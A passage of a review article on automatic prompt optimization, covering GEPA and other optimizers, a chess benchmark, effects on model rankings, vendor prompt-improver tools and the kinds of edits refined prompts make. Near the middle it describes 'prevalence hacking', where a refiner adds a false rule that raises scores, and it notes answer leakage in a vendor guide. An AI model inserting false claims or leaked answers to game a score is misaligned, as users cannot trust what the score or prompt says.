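The researchers derive a pre-test from this explanation. A developer writes 10 to 20 candidate prompts, scores them on 20 held-out questions, and compares the best one with zero-shot. If it leads by more than 2 points, a proper search is worthwhile. Otherwise, the developer keeps the zero-shot prompt and works on something else. The test takes about ten minutes and costs about \$5. In their data, it perfectly separated HelpSteer2 from the other three tasks.

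The 2-point threshold is somewhat doubtful because it comes from the same four tasks. The best gain from a full search was 6.8 points on HelpSteer2 and at most 1.1 elsewhere, so almost any threshold in between would have looked equally good. The pre-test also uses only 20 questions, which the researchers consider too few for choosing between prompts. When each answer is simply right or wrong, one extra right answer adds 5 points, and the best of twenty candidates will often gain that much by luck. Graded scores would help, as would testing the winning candidate on a second batch of questions.

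A separate experiment in the paper measured how much prompts matter in a pipeline of two models. The researchers wrote ten prompts for each model and tried all 100 pairings on 30 questions, for three tasks and two target models. Differences between questions accounted for 19% to 91% of the variation in scores, while each model's prompt accounted for less than 1%. Particular pairings never had a statistically significant effect beyond the separate effects of their two prompts. The best pair scored 0 to 3.3 points higher than the pair chosen one prompt at a time, so a developer could probably have tuned each prompt separately and lost little.

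This result weakens the case for compute-intensive searches over combinations of prompts, at least in short pipelines. It is weaker evidence against reflective rewriting, because the ten prompts differed in strategy, tone and structure, but none was written in response to the pipeline's failures. A prompt that fixes a specific failure could have a larger effect.

### Good fixed prompts as competition

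An optimizer should also have to beat the simple prompts a competent developer would try first. Singh (2026) made this comparison in *MAGE* on hard arithmetic word problems, with 30 training problems, 50 test problems and GPT-4o-mini as the target model. MAGE extends GEPA with a memory of earlier runs, extra selection criteria and an adjustable evaluator. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Prompt | Test score (%) |
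|---|---|
| Fixed prompt written for maths problems | 70.0 |
| Fixed general prompt to reason step by step | 68.0 |
| Seed prompt | 62.4 |
| Prompt refined by MAGE | 46.4 |
| Prompt refined by GEPA | 34.0 |

Both reflective optimizers made the seed prompt much worse. Both fixed prompts beat the seed prompt without any optimization. OPRO returned the seed prompt unchanged in every run. MIPROv2 started from a step-by-step prompt that scored 71.1% and finished at 68.9%.

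Singh attributes GEPA's 28-point loss to overfitting, meaning that the refiner wrote rules that suited the 30 training problems but misled the model on others. With so few problems, a handful of similar failures can dominate what the refiner reads. But overfitting normally produces a high training score, and in the one run with published details GEPA reached only 40% in training. The seed prompt scored 33% on the training problems and 62.4% on the test problems, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. Singh also wrote his own version of GEPA, and notes that some of the training scores are impossible with 30 problems. On a set of logic puzzles, the same code scored 79.2%, the same as the seed prompt. GEPA's 34% is therefore weak evidence about the method in general, though the fixed prompts' strong results don't depend on it.

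*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* used more training data and found no such failure. Its reflective optimizer averaged between 74.0% and 74.3% over six datasets whether it had 100, 200 or 300 labelled examples, slightly below the zero-shot prompt's 74.5%. The refined prompt beat the zero-shot prompt in six of the eighteen combinations of dataset and training size, tied in one and lost in eleven.

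The researchers then used the same labelled examples more simply, by putting some directly into the prompt. A fixed set of 200 examples averaged 77.8%. Picking the five examples most similar to each question, from a pool of 300, averaged 78.3%. On elementary maths questions, the second method scored 66.0%, ten points above the best refined prompt. The evidence is modest, since each dataset had 200 test items, the target was again GPT-4o-mini, and the search stopped after three rounds. The researchers tested only the top configurations against each other and found no significant differences. Even so, someone with a few hundred labelled examples should probably try showing them to the model before asking a refiner to turn them into rules.

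### The chess benchmark

These studies use few target models, most of them old or small. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, compared eight target models. They used 1,118 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, half for the prompt search and half for the test. The target model receives a position as text with a list of legal moves, and must return one move in JSON. Each puzzle takes one to five moves, and the model must find them all.

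Chess suits this kind of test because a program can check each answer at almost no cost, and new games provide new puzzles when the old ones become too easy for the models. The whole study cost about \$800 and included 141 runs, three for nearly every combination of six optimizers and eight target models. Every search started from the same seed prompt, "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." The refiner was Gemini 3.5 Flash, which solved 55% of the test puzzles itself, more than any target model.

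| Target model | Seed prompt (%) | GEPA (%) | Best optimizer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.84 | 5.66 | 5.90 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.27 | 9.30 | 9.30 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.47 | 10.44 | 10.44 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.63 | 12.28 | 12.28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.49 | 16.28 | 16.28 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.30 | 27.01 | 33.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.72 | 31.48 | no gain |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.90 | 32.20 | 32.74 |

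The last column slightly overstates the gains, because it picks the best of several optimizers by their test scores. Counting every combination of model and optimizer gives a fairer idea of how often refinement helps. Of 47 average scores, 25 were above the seed prompt's, 16 were below it and 6 were the same. Lesort and colleagues mark 14 of the gains as statistically significant. They didn't adjust for the number of comparisons, but chance alone would produce only about two significant gains. So some of the gains are real, and they occurred in four models: Jev, Qwen, DeepSeek and Flash Lite.

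GEPA had the best typical result, raising the average for six of the eight models, though never by much more than 2 points. Flash Lite's 7.6-point gain came from SIMBA, an optimizer that compares successful and failed runs and then adds either a rule or a worked example. Its winning prompts for Flash Lite averaged 930 characters, 78% of which were worked examples. A method that adds examples without changing the instruction did nearly as well, at 33.2%, while GEPA's rewriting gained 0.7 points on the same model. Most of Flash Lite's improvement therefore seems to have come from the examples.

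None of the six optimizers improved GPT-5.6 Luna, which the researchers ran at its low reasoning setting. Two found nothing better than the seed prompt and returned it, and the other four lowered the average. The largest drop, from 31.7% to 23.2%, came from a simple method that collects examples from the model's own correct answers. The same method raised Flash Lite's average by 6 points.

A prompt that helps one model can also fail on another. The researchers ran prompts from seven of the models on each of the others, and scores rose in 31 of the 49 pairings and fell in 16. Flash Lite's prompt lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. The prompt that transferred best came from Jev, a system that can only choose from the list of legal moves, and it improved all seven. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) reports that revisions that improve one benchmark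 also often fail on another, and that optimizers good at logical reasoning can substantially worsen results in mathematics.

Solving puzzles is only part of playing chess well, so Lesort and colleagues also had three of the improved models play up to ten moves against Stockfish, a strong chess program, from ten starting positions. Flash Lite's average move worsened its position by 0.56 pawns with the seed prompt and 0.53 with the refined one. The changes for Flash Lite, Qwen and DeepSeek were not significant.

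### What tuning does to model rankings

Flash Lite scored more than five points below Luna and Muse Spark with the seed prompt, but above both after tuning. Its 1.1-point lead over Muse Spark is well within the noise of three runs, while its lead over Luna is clearer. Flash Lite also costs about a tenth as much per move with the seed prompt, although the added examples raise that cost. Someone choosing by seed scores would therefore have picked a much more expensive model that was no better.

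Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, studied this problem with five models from 2024, which they had to keep anonymous. They ranked the models on eight datasets with a shared prompt, tuned the instructions for each model separately with TextGrad, and ranked them again. To compare the two rankings they used Kendall's tau, which counts pairs of models. If $C$ pairs stay in the same order and $D$ pairs swap, then, ignoring ties,

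$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

A tau of 1 means that the order didn't change, and unrelated rankings average 0. The average tau was 0.23, which means that roughly six of the ten pairs formed by the five models kept their order. On grade-school maths problems, an open model with 8 billion parameters replaced a large commercial model in first place. On a task of sorting requests to a digital assistant, where the models already did well, the order hardly changed.

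Sadjoli and colleagues ran each optimization only once, so some of the swaps between models with nearly equal scores are probably noise. Their advice is sensible for a company that plans to tune its prompt, since it should compare the models as it will use them. The untuned ranking is more useful to a company that will use a plain instruction. A tuned ranking also holds only for a particular optimizer. In the chess study, GEPA alone would have left Flash Lite in third place.

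### A null result on a reasoning model

Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, tested four families of prompt optimizer on qwen3.8-flash with its reasoning mode on. The three business-style tasks were financial analysis, extracting terms from contracts, and mathematics. Two of the families treat the prompt as a set of slots, such as role, constraints, examples and output format, and change one slot at a time. The other two were GEPA and ESPO, which groups rewrites by strategy and chooses among them. None produced a significant gain, and on the financial task GEPA improved the score by only 0.24 points.

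Some searches lowered scores sharply. One version started from a prompt that a set of rules had already altered to suit the model's supposed strengths and weaknesses, and its scores depended heavily on the random seed. On the financial task, where the unaltered prompt scored 66.7, three of five runs scored about 13 and the other two about 57. One of three runs on contracts also collapsed. When the same search started from the unaltered prompt, it matched the baseline in all 12 runs.

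The collapse may be mainly a fault in the rules, because the altered prompts they produced already scored badly before the search began. It doesn't show that GEPA or an ordinary rewrite would be as unstable. Still, a developer should run a search several times and keep the old prompt for comparison. On contracts, one run scored 97.8 and another scored 17.4, so a developer who ran the search once could have seen only the high score.

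#### What twenty test items can show

Most of the comparisons used 5 items for development, 8 for validation and 20 for the final test. Yang and Li treat differences of less than one point as noise because repeated runs of the same prompt on the same day differed by about 0.7 points. That figure includes variation in the model's answers but not variation from the choice of the 20 test items, which matters much more when predicting results on new items.

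Suppose that a refined prompt really fixes one item in ten and breaks none, a gain of 10 points. If each item is simply right or wrong, a test of 20 items has a 12% chance of including none of the items it fixes:

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

With 20 items, a refined prompt would have to fix at least six, a 30-point gain, to reach significance at the 5% level on the standard test for paired answers, even if it broke none. A prompt with a true gain of 10 points would reach significance about 1% of the time. Yang and Li's tasks give partial credit, which makes them somewhat more sensitive, but "no significant gain" on 20 items still doesn't rule out a gain that most users would welcome.

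The size of the search matters too. Five development items and a search budget of eight give an optimizer very little to learn from, and the small elicitation gap was measured under those limits.

One much larger comparison used 190 difficult science questions from a benchmark called GPQA-Diamond. The unrefined prompt scored 87.3%, and five other versions scored between 85.3% and 86.8%. GEPA found no acceptable rewrite in 28 attempts. Each score is uncertain by about five points either way, so the result makes a large gain unlikely but is little evidence for or against a gain of two or three points.

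Changes in the service could be larger than such differences. When Yang and Li sent the identical prompt to the same service two days later, the score fell to 65.0%. It later recovered, and they attribute the drop to an unannounced change by the provider. They also found that a gateway which resells access to several models had answered some of their requests for gpt-6 with another model without telling them, and they excluded those results. A developer who tested an old prompt and a new one two days apart could have mistaken either change for an effect of the new prompt.

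#### Three kinds of headroom

Yang and Li use their results to divide headroom by cause. A model may lack the knowledge for a task, a limit on output may cut off its answer, or the model may make what they call protocol errors, such as returning the wrong format or misreading the instructions. They argue that prompt optimization can fix only protocol errors. If knowledge is missing, the developer should use a better model or give the model documents to consult.

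The paper's evidence for the three parts (output limits, missing knowledge and protocol errors) is uneven. When answers were capped at 150 tokens to test output limits, all six approaches fell to about the grader's lowest score. The test of missing knowledge used questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, and every approach got 2 or 3 out of 30 right. GEPA's refiner wrote down chemistry conventions and some physics rules that didn't help with new questions. Scores that low could hide a small improvement, but a second round with 100 questions also ended in a tie. Prompts are supposed to help with protocol errors, but the paper reports gains there only from a simulator, of 0.9 to 2.9 points. The HelpSteer2 result supports that claim better than anything in the paper.

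One of Yang and Li's results fits poorly with the overall conclusion. On gpt-6, GEPA raised the financial score from 70 to 84, partly by reconstructing the scoring rubric. They estimate that about 10 points of the gain were genuine and attribute them to clearer instructions about the order of calculations and the meaning of accounting terms. The slot-based search had found no room for improvement on this task, so free rewriting evidently produced instructions that changing slots couldn't. The gain was measured on the same small test set as the null results, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on its size.

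### Do better models gain less?

Zhang and colleagues think the benefit of refinement is shrinking. Developers now train models to reason in steps, produce structured output and use tools, all of which required careful prompts a few years ago. Refinement adds less if training has already produced the behavior that a refined prompt would have elicited.

In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, Khan (2025) tested hand-written prompts by giving three OpenAI models grade-school maths problems in three ways: as bare questions, with a request to think step by step, and with strict rules. In the strict version, he told the models to act as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine", use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, and avoid outside common sense.

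| Model | Problems | Errors, bare question | Errors, step by step | Errors, strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 14 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 79 | 48 | 79 |

The strict rules seemed to stop GPT-4o from adding its own assumptions, but they led GPT-5 to reject ordinary English. One problem described a lemonade stand that sold 15 cups at \$2 each on Monday and 20 cups "at the same price" on Tuesday. GPT-5 replied that it was unclear whether this meant \$2 a cup or \$30 in total. Khan calls this a "Prompting Inversion", in which constraints that help one model hinder a stronger one.

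The GPT-4o advantage is four problems out of a hundred and could be luck. The GPT-5 result is more reliable, because chance would not usually produce 31 extra errors in 1,317 problems. With GPT-5, the strict rules did worse than the step-by-step prompt but no worse than the bare question.

The same table also contains evidence against shrinking benefits. The step-by-step prompt removed a similar share of the remaining errors on each model: 36% on GPT-4o mini, 42% on GPT-4o and 39% on GPT-5. It gained only 2.4 points on GPT-5, compared with 5 on each of the older models, but a model that is already right 94% of the time can't gain many points. That limit comes from the test as much as from the model. The chess scores show that there is still plenty of room for improvement on harder tasks.

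The chess results don't follow a simple trend either. The weakest model, GPT-4o Mini, gained practically nothing, and the biggest gain went to Flash Lite, the third strongest of the eight targets. The two strongest, Luna and Muse Spark, had no significant gain, but they also wrote thousands of tokens of reasoning per move, while the other models that generate text wrote about a dozen. Perhaps long reasoning already does what worked examples do for a model that answers immediately. That would explain the pattern without a general rule about stronger models, but none of these studies tested it by running the same model with and without reasoning.

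Gains from supplying missing information are probably the most durable. Training can't give a model the unwritten rules of a housing office, even if it can make the model return clean JSON. Singh's paper includes a small example with a phone assistant built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The assistant had to call a taxi-booking tool for all 20 transport requests, including "Navigate me to the hotel", which sounds more like a request for a map. It chose the right tool for one request by default and for about 19 after refinement. The refined prompt only had to state that one rule, so the result is weak evidence of the assistant's general ability. But a much stronger model might also open a map for the hotel request, because the preference for taxis was the developer's own.

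## Does a rewrite help when no score guides it?

Most people who ask a model for a better prompt probably have no labelled examples to test it on. They paste in a request, ask for an improved version and run whatever comes back.

Without a score, the refiner can still help by putting the instructions in a sensible order, specifying the output format, removing contradictions and asking for reasoning before the answer. It can also add details that almost any user would want. Where users differ, though, it has to guess or ask. For the housing office, whether a broken lift is an emergency depends on who lives on the upper floors, and the staff could settle that in a few seconds if asked.

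### Rewriting with and without feedback

*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a rewrite helps when the refiner is given no results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, was both refiner and target. The tasks were science questions (GPQA-Diamond), logic puzzles about who is telling the truth (Web of Lies), and arithmetic with made-up operators (Multistep Arithmetic). Each search started from a plain prompt such as "Answer the given multiple choice question."

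In one version, the refiner had to rephrase the prompt without changing its meaning. In another, it had to rewrite the prompt to improve the quality and accuracy of the output. It saw no questions or answers in either version. In the version with feedback, the refiner read three questions each round, with the target model's attempts and the correct answers. It then used written criticism to revise the prompt, as TextGrad does. Every version ran for ten rounds, and the researchers repeated each one 30 times.

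The table gives a p-value for each comparison, which is the probability of a lead at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good. The researchers counted p-values below 0.025 as significant.

| Test | Rephrasing beats the original | "Improve" beats the original | Feedback beats "improve" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.43 | 0.00001 | 0.0045 |
| Multistep Arithmetic | 0.87 | 0.002 | 0.00001 |
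| Web of Lies | 0.93 | 0.9995 | 0.00001 |

Rephrasing alone had no measurable benefit. Asking for an improvement helped on two of the three tests, so a refiner can improve a prompt without seeing any results. On Web of Lies, asking for an improvement probably lowered scores, since a p-value that close to 1 arises when the rewritten prompts score consistently lower than the original. Refining with feedback did better than refining without it on the puzzles and the arithmetic. The GPQA p-value is also below the threshold, but the researchers don't list GPQA among the improvements in their discussion. The p-values don't measure how large the differences were, and the paper presents the accuracies only in charts.

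#### Why the feedback helps

Melcer and colleagues found evidence that the refiner does not learn from the target model's mistakes, though the word "gradient" suggests that it does. If it did, training on wrong answers should lower accuracy. They replaced the correct answers with wrong ones: the next option along in GPQA, a random verdict in Web of Lies, and a number off by up to ten in the arithmetic. Accuracy did not drop significantly on any test, and the model did not learn to give the wrong answers even after a hundred rounds of training on them.

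Removing the answers altogether made a significant difference only on Web of Lies. The target model often gives up on these puzzles and answers "unknown", which is usually wrong. A refiner that never sees an answer has no evidence of this, but one that sees even random answers may infer that the puzzles need definite answers. On the other two tests, the refiner apparently needed only the questions and the attempts. The researchers think the refiner mostly picks up general advice, such as reasoning in steps or keeping the answer within the length limit, and rarely learns anything from a particular question.

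This is encouraging for people with no labelled data, who can still run a prompt on a few real inputs and show the refiner the unmarked outputs. But they lose a reliable way to choose among several drafts. In a follow-up on Web of Lies, picking the best of five drafts by validation score beat accepting every new draft. Testing a single draft against the old prompt showed no significant benefit.

Wrong feedback can also raise the score. In some runs, the researchers had a second model mark the answers instead of using the answer key. On one puzzle, the target model answered "unknown" for all three people. The marking model responded that all three told the truth, although one person's status was impossible to determine. The refiner then wrote that these puzzles "are designed to have definitive answers", and later revisions made the claim more forceful. The claim is false, but it raised the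 score because most of the puzzles do have definite answers, a trick the researchers call "prevalence hacking". When they tested the prompt's eight parts separately, the part with this instruction stood out. A user without an answer key could easily accept such a rule because it reads like ordinary encouragement to try harder.

### Guessing what the user wants

Benchmark questions have right answers, but in a chat often only the user can judge whether an answer is good. Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, collected real ChatGPT conversations in which a user was unhappy with a reply. A refiner model read the conversation so far and rewrote the message that led to that reply, and a chatbot answered the new version. With GPT-4o in both roles, the new reply beat the old one in about 80% of cases and lost in 19%.

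GPT-4o was also the judge, which is one reason for caution. A bigger problem is that the old replies came from the logs, so the old and new replies may come from different models as well as different prompts. GPT-4o might have beaten many of the old replies even with the user's original wording. When Llama-3-8B, a small open model, both rewrote the prompts and answered them, the new replies won only 36% of the time. When GPT-4o answered Llama's rewrites, the new replies won 59% of the time. GPT-4o did much better with its own rewrites than with Llama's, so some rewrites are clearly better than others, but it is uncertain whether either set was better than what the users had typed.

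The study is more informative about what happens when a model guesses at details the user left out. Five of the researchers checked 100 rewrites and judged that 74% strongly kept the user's intent, 21% somewhat kept it and 5% did worse. Most of the rewrites relied on added assumptions, which the researchers rated "very" plausible in about two thirds of those cases. One rewrite that lost was based on the assumption that the user had Excel 2016. More plausible assumptions didn't clearly lead to better replies. GPT-4o's rewrites won slightly more often in conversations of at least five turns, 83% against 78%, presumably because the user had revealed more by then. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that early in a conversation, a model should ask a follow-up question instead of guessing.

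#### Hidden rewriting in image generation

An older experiment shows more clearly the harm a wrong guess can do, because every user had the same kind of goal and the researchers could measure success. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people in December 2023 to reproduce a picture by writing prompts for an image model. Each person made at least ten attempts, and the closest copies earned a bonus. The researchers randomly assigned people to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 silently rewriting every prompt, which was the default for developers who used DALL-E 3.

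When DALL-E 3 received people's prompts mostly unchanged, the average similarity to the target was 0.0164 higher than with DALL-E 2. When GPT-4 rewrote the prompts first, it was only 0.0069 higher. The rewriting removed 58% of the gain, with a 95% interval from 40% to 76%. GPT-4 often added unwanted details or slightly changed the meaning.

The researchers also ran the prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3, and similarity rose by 0.0084. So people whose prompts GPT-4 rewrote did about as well as if they had never adapted their prompts to the new model. All these differences are small, since even the full gain was about a fifth of a standard deviation.

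Copying a picture is also close to the worst case for a refiner that tends to add detail. Someone who types "a cat in a hat" and wants an attractive image might well prefer the rewrite. The participants never saw the rewritten prompts, so they couldn't correct them. A refiner that shows users its rewrites should do less damage.

### What practitioners report

Individual users disagree about how well models write prompts, and their reports are anecdotes. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in September that leading models had become competent at writing prompts for themselves and each other. A year earlier, he had doubted that they had seen enough good prompts in training to outdo a moderately experienced person. He thinks newer models have seen more examples and that developers have probably trained them to write prompts, but he calls this a hunch based on a few months of useful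 results.

In *I Finally Understand Why LLMs Suck at Writing Prompts*, Caulfield describes a worse experience with plot.fyi, his film-classification project. He wanted a list of films with an "old dark house" plot, in which a group gathers at an isolated house and a mystery emerges. The model's version of his prompt required the gathered people to confront or solve the mystery themselves. That ruled out dozens of films in which a detective arrives and treats the group as suspects.

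The rewrite had four required conditions, and errors in such a list add up quickly. If each condition wrongly excluded a tenth of the relevant films, independently of the others, about a third of them would disappear:

$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34$$

A rewrite can also make a prompt too broad. Caulfield had Claude write 200 prompts for recognising directors' styles. The one for Chris Columbus, who directed *Home Alone*, described warm family entertainment in cozy suburbs, and it tagged about one film in ten. When Caulfield had Claude check the tagged films again, it found no defensible case for two out of three. He says asking whether a film is reminiscent of the director works better. The name probably gives the model more information than a list of traits that thousands of films share.

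Caulfield's explanation is that a model normally turns a broad request into detailed working criteria, which it can revise. When it writes a prompt for someone else, it includes those criteria, and the target model treats them as fixed requirements. His account of what happens inside the model is speculation, but the danger of turning a guess into a requirement seems real. One reader replied that it works better to run the prompt first and ask for changes based on the output, which fits the results of Melcer and colleagues.

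The two reports may not conflict much. Caulfield applied his prompts to a whole film collection, where one mistake in a definition repeats many times. Someone who asks for a single prompt and reads the result can notice a bad guess and fix it.

#### Prompts for sub-agents

Willison also notes that Anthropic uses sub-agents extensively in Claude Code, where one agent hands part of a job to another. Like the conductor in *Meta-Prompting*, the lead agent can draw on the whole task when it writes the instructions, but typically nobody scores them before the sub-agent acts on them. If the work comes back wrong, the lead agent can write clearer instructions. But if the lead agent has misunderstood the user, the sub-agent may be unable to notice, because it may see only the instructions.

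### Tools from Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies offer developers tools that rewrite prompts. Anthropic's prompt improver finds any examples in the prompt, drafts a version with clearly marked sections, adds instructions to reason in steps, and rewrites the examples to show that reasoning. Anthropic recommends, but doesn't require, that developers also describe what is wrong with the current outputs and supply ideal ones. The tool did no automated testing against benchmarks when it launched in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic adds Claude-powered prompt optimizer to its AI development console*. Anthropic warns in its documentation that the new prompts produce longer and slower responses, and suggests simpler prompts where speed or cost matters.

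The documentation claims that the added reasoning instructions typically improve performance, but it gives no figures. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Improve your prompts in the developer console*, reports two results. In one test, Claude 3 Haiku, now an old model, matched sentences to the titles of the Wikipedia articles they came from, and its accuracy rose "by 30%" after the rewrite. Anthropic doesn't specify whether this means 30 percentage points or a relative increase, so a model that started at 50% could have reached either 80% or 65%. In the other test, all ten summaries met a word limit after the rewrite, but the announcement doesn't report how many did before.

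OpenAI's documentation page *Prompt optimizer* describes two versions of the tool. The chat version rewrites a prompt to follow current best practices and needs no data. The other version uses a dataset of at least three responses with ratings or grader results, but OpenAI plans to shut it down on November 30, 2026. The page claims that the tool "generally provides a strict improvement", again without figures, and warns that a new prompt may do worse on some inputs.

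A separate guide, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Prompt Migration and Improvement using the new prompt optimizer*, does include measurements. GPT-5 wrote 30 scripts from a seed prompt and 30 from its rewrite, all to find the most frequent words in a text. Both sets scored 100% for exact results, so the rewrite couldn't improve accuracy. It did cut the average running time from 7.9 to 7.0 seconds and peak memory from 3,626 to 578 kilobytes. However, OpenAI had deliberately put contradictions in the seed prompt. The rewrite also contains a complete working solution, which is answer leakage, and GPT-5 may have saved the memory by copying it.

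The guide's other test, FailSafeQA, is more interesting because the refined prompt contains no answers. It consists of questions about financial documents, with deliberate faults such as misspelled questions and badly scanned text. OpenAI reports that with the refined prompt, a model judge's share of top ratings rose from 32% to 54% for coping with these faults, and from 80% to 95% for relying only on the document. OpenAI doesn't report how many questions it used.

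The refined prompt also includes instructions for handling misspellings, missing words, non-financial phrasing and scanning errors. The benchmark introduces exactly these faults, but the seed prompt mentions none of them. OpenAI says it pressed the "Optimize" button once and gave no further instructions, so it is unclear why the refined prompt matches the test so closely. A developer whose documents have less familiar problems might gain less.

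## What do the rewritten prompts change?

A ten-point gain can come from different kinds of edits. The refiner may remove something from the seed prompt that was hindering the target model, state a rule that the user left unstated, ask the target model to work in a certain way, or supply facts and even answers. Each kind of edit supports a different conclusion about the target model, and many refined prompts combine several kinds.

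### Removing a handicap

Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, setting it to make a prompt worse by adding irrelevant information while keeping everything the model needed. The original prompt told GPT-5 Mini to answer the question and end with the answer in an exact format. GEPA's version kept both instructions but scattered trivia among them: honey never spoils, the Nile is over 6,650 kilometres long, dolphins sleep with one eye open. GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%.

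Both prompts used a placeholder, the words "final answer" in angle brackets, to show where the answer should go. With the trivia present, GPT-5 Mini was no worse at mathematics, but it ended most of its responses by copying the placeholder instead of filling it in.

If someone started from the cluttered prompt and had a refiner delete the trivia, the score would rise by 66 points. That gain would show only that the seed prompt was bad, because the original 10% score didn't measure mathematical ability. OpenAI's guide has a milder version of this problem, since its seed prompt contained deliberate contradictions for the optimizer to remove.

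### Stating an unsaid rule

Cho and colleagues print several prompts that ask Gemma 7B, a small model, to rate how similar two sentences are. The hand-written prompt asked it to rate the pair "from 0 (definitely not) to 5 (perfectly)" and scored 20.0%. The refined prompt also labeled 1 "probably not", 2 "possibly", 3 "probably" and 4 "almost perfectly". It scored 50.0%, even though it left out the 5.

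Gemma could presumably already compare two sentences, but it had to guess what this dataset meant by a 2 or a 3, as a person would have. The lower score therefore partly measured how well Gemma guessed a convention, and the gain shows that it can apply the scale once the scale is explained. Some of the gain may also come from spelling answers as expected, because the benchmark accepts only exact matches on tasks with written answers.

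### Asking for a way of working

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (Battle and Gollapudi, 2024) compares two templates for grade-school maths problems. One asked for "Just the numerical answer". The other added a line for reasoning before the answer, beginning "Let's think step by step". With no system message, Llama2-70B solved 18 of 100 problems using the first template and 63 using the second. The smaller Llama2-13B solved 7 and 47. Both models are long out of date, but the comparison is unusually well controlled.

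The extra line contains no arithmetic and no fact about any problem, so it can't have supplied the missing ability. It let the model write down intermediate results and use them in the next step. Llama2-70B could solve most of these problems if it wrote out its working, which takes time and tokens, but it mostly couldn't solve them in one go. This conclusion is still more favourable to the model than those in the previous two cases.

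A refiner can also adjust the wording of such a request. In an experiment with InstructGPT, APE's search found a version that added "to be sure we have the right answer" and beat the best human wording by 3%, according to Communications of the ACM's *Automating Tools for Prompt Engineering*. Andrei Muresanu, one of APE's developers, suspects that models sometimes reproduce the mistakes in their training text unless a prompt asks for a correct answer, though a gain this small doesn't need much explanation.

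### Supplying facts

In one of the puzzles used by Cho and colleagues, the model has to pick which of two sentences has its adjectives in the normal English order, such as "awful gold knife" rather than "gold awful knife". The hand-written prompt only asks which sentence is right. A refined prompt for Qwen3-8B lists the whole order (opinion, size, age, shape, colour, origin, material, purpose) and adds that "rubber" counts as a material. With this prompt, the model scored 99%.

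The score shows that Qwen3-8B can apply a list of adjective types, but not that it had already learned the list. It may well have, since prompts from six other optimizers all scored above 96%. But some of those prompts may also contain the list, so a fair test would need a prompt without it.

Missing knowledge was probably a bigger obstacle when Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write low-level programs for a recent AMD chip. GPT-4o had up to ten attempts per program and saw the compiler's error messages, but its programs used on average 4.25% of the chip's capacity for vector arithmetic. During GEPA's search, the feedback function looked up passages in the technical manuals that matched each error and passed them to the refiner. A single prompt from that search raised the figure to 26.85%, though GPT-4o had no access to the manuals while it was working.

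So GPT-4o can use the documentation when someone else has found the relevant parts, but the result doesn't show that it already knew about them and failed to mention them. The search also used the same programs that the researchers later scored. This is reasonable for a developer who needs those programs, but it is weak evidence about new ones. In the extreme case, called answer leakage, the prompt supplies the solution.

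A single prompt can be hard to place in one category. GEPA's HotpotQA prompt mostly gives a search strategy, but its example query, "Madeira archipelago population in 2011", looks like a leftover from a training question. The example would amount to a supplied answer only if the test included a question about Madeira.

### A preregistered case

*Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (Han and Kim, 2026) gives a more recent example of mixed changes. Han and Kim preregistered their hypotheses, measures and statistical tests before the main runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the target model and Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the refiner. GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad each rewrote the prompts for three tasks, three times per task, with at most 500 calls to the target model per run.

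In two of the tasks, HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0, Haiku answered questions from supplied text, which for SQuAD 2.0 was a single passage per question. The seed prompt required Haiku to reply with "a single JSON object and nothing else", to keep the answer to 20 words, and to write "UNANSWERABLE" if the text didn't contain the answer. For HotpotQA, it also required the titles of the supporting paragraphs. The optimizers could rewrite all of this, but their only score was exact match, the share of answers identical to the expected one. Han and Kim wanted to know what would happen to the other requirements.

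On HotpotQA, compliance with the other requirements seemed to fall sharply. GEPA raised exact match from 0.193 to 0.536, but it also raised the share of responses that broke the citation rule by 22 percentage points. MIPROv2 raised that share by 42 points. All three optimizers did damage by the criterion that Han and Kim had set in advance.

#### The missing answers

Han and Kim then noticed that failures on citations, length and unanswerable questions rose and fell together, which suggested a common cause. Haiku was limited to 200 tokens per response, and under the refined prompts it often used them all reasoning in prose before it got to the JSON object. The scoring rules counted a response with no JSON object as failing every requirement that applied, so one cut-off response could produce several failures. These cut-off responses accounted for 1,092 of the 1,110 new citation failures,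 and every unreadable response in the study was exactly 200 tokens long.

The researchers ran the same HotpotQA prompts again with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

| HotpotQA | Seed prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, 200 tokens | 0.193 | 0.536 | 0.406 | 0.517 |
| Exact match, 1,024 tokens | 0.193 | 0.622 | 0.639 | 0.549 |
| No readable answer, 200 tokens | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
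| No readable answer, 1,024 tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reasoning before the JSON object, 1,024 tokens | 2.7% | 38.9% | 62.2% | 25.7% |

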